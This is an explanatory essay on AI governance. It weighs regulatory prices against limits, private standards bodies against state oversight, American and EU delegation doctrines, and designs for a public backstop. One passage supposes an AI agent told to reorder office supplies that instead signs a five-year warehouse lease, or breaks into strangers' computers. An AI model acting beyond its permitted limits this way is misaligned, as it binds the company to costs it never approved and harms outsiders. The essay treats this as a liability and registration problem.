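A limit becomes relatively better if the regulator is also unsure how strongly companies will respond to a price, and enough of this uncertainty would reverse the first result. A limit also becomes better if testing tends to cost more when it matters more. A model with unfamiliar abilities may be both harder to test and more dangerous, and a company paid a fixed price would then test less just when the public most needed the tests. Weitzman's example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering the flights may be wasteful, but offering a price for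 them could produce too few.

A price works better when many companies with independent costs contribute to the same goal, because one company's extra effort makes up for another's cutback. With four such companies instead of one, Δ in the steep example rises from −2 to 0.25. This could apply to common mistakes by hundreds of business tools, but not to biological weapons, because extra testing by Anthropic can't make up for a test that Moonshot skipped.

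Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that jurisdictions can still use the sign of the original formula to choose between prices and quantities when pollution crosses borders and each pursues its own interest, provided that their uncertainties are independent.

Both instruments are public, since a government sets and enforces the price or the limit. Weitzman's result therefore counts against the inference that ignorance calls for decentralisation, but it doesn't show whether a private committee writes better standards than an agency, which depends on the concern.

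### Four questions to ask about any concern

1. Is the knowledge local? People who do the work have an advantage if the important facts are about that work. They have much less of one if the facts are about a model that a public laboratory can test.
2. Do the victims deal with the firm? Customers can bargain, complain or leave. Strangers usually need the law.
3. Is the harm reversible? If it is, a private body can learn from its mistakes. If it isn't, somebody needs the power to act first.
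4. Is the question technical or one of value? Experts can work out how to measure an error rate, but their expertise doesn't tell them who should suffer the errors.

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because a single one can outweigh the rest. The table applies the questions to five concerns.

| Concern | Local knowledge? | Victims deal with the firm? | Reversible? | Technical or value? |
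|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable business tool | Mostly | Usually | Usually | Technical |
| Biased hiring software | Partly | Not with its maker | Sometimes | Largely value |
| Wrong voting information | Yes, in election offices | Users do, other voters don't | Not after the polls close | Mostly technical |
| Agent exceeding its limits | Partly | Sometimes | Sometimes | Technical, except for who should pay |
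| Open-weight model with dangerous abilities | Mostly not | No | No | Both |

Private bodies can handle most of the concern about unreliable business tools. A law firm can try Tenet on old cases, require a standard in its contract and switch to a competitor, and professional discipline gives its lawyers a reason to check the answers. The state still has to run the courts and punish fraud. It might need to do more if 1,000 firms relied on Tenet and one update made the tool misread the same deadline for all of them. The firms' contracts might limit Harvey's liability to a year's fees, while their clients could lose far more.

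**Biased hiring software.** An employer knows the job and the software's maker knows the product, but the applicant knows little about either, can't ask for different software, and may never find out why she was rejected. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) suggests two ways for a government to set the required outcome. It could prohibit tools from producing disparities that would violate American employment law if the case were fully litigated. Or it could choose one of the many incompatible statistical measures of bias and set a maximum. Private auditors could then do the measuring.

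New York City is an example of a government leaving out the limit. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law that makes employers commission a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary, but the law sets no pass mark. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may have complied, because employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether their software falls under the law, but applicants can't tell which ones did.

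**A chatbot giving wrong voting information.** The state has better local knowledge here, because election offices know where people vote and when the polls close. They could publish this information in a form that chatbots can use. Developers or private testers could then check the answers every day and correct mistakes much faster than a regulator could issue an order. Speed matters because people cannot vote once the election is over. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the organiser $6 million in September, eight months later.

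A law against deliberately giving voters a false election date is fairly easy to justify. Giving an agency power over everything chatbots tell people about candidates would be much more dangerous, since the officials in charge may want to be re-elected. Competing private rules are safer for political opinions, even if some of those rules are poor.

**An agent acting outside its permitted limits.** Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reorder office supplies, and the agent signs a five-year lease for a warehouse. The company and the agent's developer are best placed to design its permissions, and a private standard can help them. But the state is needed to settle who is bound by the lease, and whom a stranger can sue if the agent breaks into their computers.

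Hadfield proposes registering AI agents, as governments already register companies, so that each agent is publicly linked to someone responsible for it. A private registry could settle matters between its members, but it couldn't bind outsiders. If businesses had to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, the government could also shut a dangerous agent out of the market by revoking its registration. This would work better against a careless company than against a criminal, whose victims may not know they are dealing with an agent.

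**An open-weight release with dangerous abilities** is the concern that most needs the state. Much of the important knowledge is about the model itself, the victims are strangers to the developer, and nobody can recall the copies. Someone also has to weigh the danger against the benefits of open models to researchers and companies such as Harvey. The developer and its closed-model rivals both have a commercial interest in that choice.

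Hadfield's proposal for registering frontier models would require commercial buyers to check that a model is registered. She thought the open-weight models available when she was writing were too small to be covered, but K3 is large enough. Suspending K3's registration would stop law-abiding businesses from using it, but criminals would keep their copies. The useful time to act is before release, but an American agency has little power over Moonshot then, so it would need China's help as well as better tests.

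### Who may choose for other people

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, describe two gaps in AI governance. The first is a technical deficit, because governments lack the companies' knowledge, and the second is a democratic deficit, because companies make choices about values for everyone else. They think private bodies can help with the technical deficit, but that only a government can set minimum requirements for everyone, decide who is liable for harm, license verifiers and give the arrangement democratic legitimacy.

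Democratic legitimacy here means that the people affected by a decision can influence it, learn the reasons for it and replace those who made it. Hadfield and Freedman mention the American railways, which agreed on time zones through a private convention. Every railway gained from a common time, and passengers who disliked the change lost very little. A standard for how many innocent people a fraud detector may flag is different because the mistakes harm some people while the savings go to others.

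Defenders of private governance can fairly reply that people don't elect an agency's staff either, and that voluntary standards leave room for disagreement, so a cautious hospital can choose a stricter standard than its neighbour. This choice may respect people's values better than a single national rule, but only if the person choosing also bears the risk. Patients have little say in their hospital's choice, and the victims of a cyberattack have no say in which standard is used.

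An elected government can still make decisions that lack legitimacy. The White House has an electoral mandate, but it has kept its framework for testing frontier models secret, so voters can't judge how officials apply it. Voters could more easily judge a private committee that published its drafts and answered objections.

Hadfield and Freedman cite a Quinnipiac survey of more than 1,500 American adults in which nearly 70% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. This is good evidence that people want more public action but poor evidence for the licensed verifiers Fathom campaigns for, because someone who wanted a new federal agency would have given the same answer.

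### American limits on delegation

In the United States, the private nondelegation doctrine limits the power Congress can give private bodies to regulate AI, because it forbids the federal government from giving a private body governmental power without supervision. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces it mainly to two cases about coal.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the largest coal producers and their miners negotiate wages and hours that would bind smaller producers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because businesses were regulating their own competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court accepted an arrangement in which boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or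 change them.

The same distinction would matter for the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. As a voluntary club, it would exercise no federal power, so the doctrine wouldn't apply. If Congress made all the Authority's standards binding on Cohere and other rivals, the law would look much like the one in *Carter Coal*. If the Commerce Department had to approve each standard first, the law would look more like the one in *Sunshine*, but new tests would have to wait for that approval, and private bodies would lose some of their speed advantage once their rules became compulsory.

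The supervision doesn't have to be demanding. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's use of a private company to help run a fund for telephone and internet services. The Court found it sufficient that the company's recommendations couldn't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An agency that approved AI standards without understanding them might therefore satisfy the doctrine while giving the public little protection.

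Courts disagree more about enforcement. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation, enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversight. It can start investigations, impose fines and sue. According to the Congressional Research Service, one federal appeals court found this enforcement power unconstitutional because the FTC could review a penalty only at the end of the process, when the penalty might already have taken effect. Another upheld the scheme because the FTC could review penalties and write rules giving itself more control. By September 2026, the Supreme Court had been asked to review both cases.

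If the stricter view prevails, Hadfield's regulatory markets would have to change in the United States, because she wants verifiers to penalise their clients. A bill that lets a verifier inspect and report, but leaves orders and fines to an official, would be legally safer.

Another constitutional argument concerns how a private body's directors are appointed. In *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, Berry (2026) argues for the Cato Institute that if Congress gives a private body government power, its directors must be appointed as federal officers are, usually through nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. For an AI standards body, this would make the directors more accountable to elected politicians, but it would weaken one of the main reasons for choosing a private body, which is to keep politicians at a distance.

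### European limits and the right to read the rules

The European Union has a similar rule, the Meroni doctrine, which comes from a 1958 judgment of its Court of Justice. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment. The Court ruled that the Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its own supervision, but not wide discretion over policy.

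The Court has since become somewhat more flexible. In 2014 it allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban certain kinds of trading in an emergency, because the law set precise conditions and courts could review each ban. That regulator is a public agency, so the judgment gives less support for granting similar powers to a private one.

How the doctrine applies to CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies writing standards for the AI Act, is unsettled. Their defenders can argue that the standards are voluntary and have no legal effect until the Commission accepts them. This defence is convincing for a standard on how to record test results, but weaker when a standards committee has to settle a policy choice that the Act left open, such as whether accuracy or human oversight takes priority when the two conflict. The Commission may not have the expertise to check the committee's decision.

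People also need to read a rule before they can object to it. Standards bodies earn money by selling copies of their standards. In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because of copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the nonprofits. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of companies and whether a product complies.

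Under this ruling, a rejected job applicant should be able to obtain a harmonised standard on hiring software without buying it. The ruling doesn't cover an ordinary private standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. The Court also didn't abolish copyright in standards or provide another way to pay for writing them. If sales fall, standards bodies may depend more on the companies that send experts, unless governments replace the lost revenue.

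### What a public backstop needs

A backstop is a public power to step in when private oversight fails. It requires information, authority to correct or halt an activity, and money. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is one of the more detailed designs. It would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

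**Information.** ARI would have government examiners test models and inspect safety practices from the start. Developers would also report every three months on how much of their own research AI had automated, using figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing that autonomous work uses. If METR's trend continued, AI time horizons would grow to about 1.8 times their length between reports, so ARI would also require a report within four business days of any major change.

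Hadfield's registry would require less. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large a model is, what data they used, how they tested it and what they know about its risks. This would be cheaper and let officials see what all developers were doing, but without inspections it would depend more on developers' honesty.

**Power to correct or halt.** Under ARI's plan, senior officials could stop a model's development, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would take effect at once and expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. This improves on the export controls that took Anthropic's models off the market without published criteria. But 72 hours is a long time for a hospital that depends on the model, so the backstop should also include milder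 powers, such as ordering a developer to disable one function.

Federal agencies' power to fine companies is less certain than it used to be. In November 2026 the Supreme Court heard a dispute over temporary worker visas in which a company argued that such cases belong in court and not with a federal agency alone. The justices seemed divided, according to *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026). If the company wins, an AI regulator might also have to sue before it could punish a developer. Suing would be slower, but it would protect companies from an agency acting as both prosecutor and judge.

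ARI would collect developers' fees in a fund that the regulator controls and pay verifiers from it. It would also limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer. The fee formula needs care because a court could find it unlawful. In April 2026 a federal court ruled against the horseracing authority's method, which based fees on the total prize money in each state and which the court considered arbitrary, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Declares FTC-Approved Horse Racing Fee Framework Unlawful* (2026). Congress could reduce this risk for AI by writing the formula into the law.

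A backstop also needs some protection from the president, which is hard to provide in the United States now that *Trump v. Slaughter* lets him dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, raises the possibility that some agencies are unlawful if Congress meant them to exist only as independent bodies. Published criteria and quick access to a court would help, because a developer could then challenge an order that served a political purpose. They would help less if the president told the agency to do nothing.

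### Whether a backstop brings the old limits back

One objection is that a state backstop needs the knowledge and speed that regulators are said to lack. Without both, officials couldn't make the backstop work, but if they have both, it isn't clear why they need private verifiers.

Hadfield replies that overseeing verifiers takes different expertise from regulating developers, or perhaps just less. A licence lets the government demand whatever data it wants from a verifier, and competing verifiers have a reason to expose each other's exaggerations. She also thinks verifiers are probably no easier for industry to capture than public regulators, because verifiers risk losing their licences.

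This reply works well for biased hiring software. Once a government has chosen a measure and a limit, a few statisticians can recalculate the results for a sample of employers. The government doesn't need to know how to repair the software or what each job involves.

For catastrophic risks, ARI largely accepts the objection. Under its plan, licensed verifiers could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but could never decide whether the framework is good enough. The government would carry out all examinations at first and permanently keep a share of them. ARI expects the government to need outside help because of "volume, not competence", so private verifiers would add staff rather than replace the government's own knowledge.

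The saving in staff could still be large. ARI lists five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- models acting autonomously

If ten developers each needed examinations in five areas four times a year, there would be 200 examinations a year. A government that kept a tenth of them would carry out 20, or four in each area. It would need far fewer examiners than an agency that did all 200, but it would still need experts in all five areas and enough work to keep their skills current.
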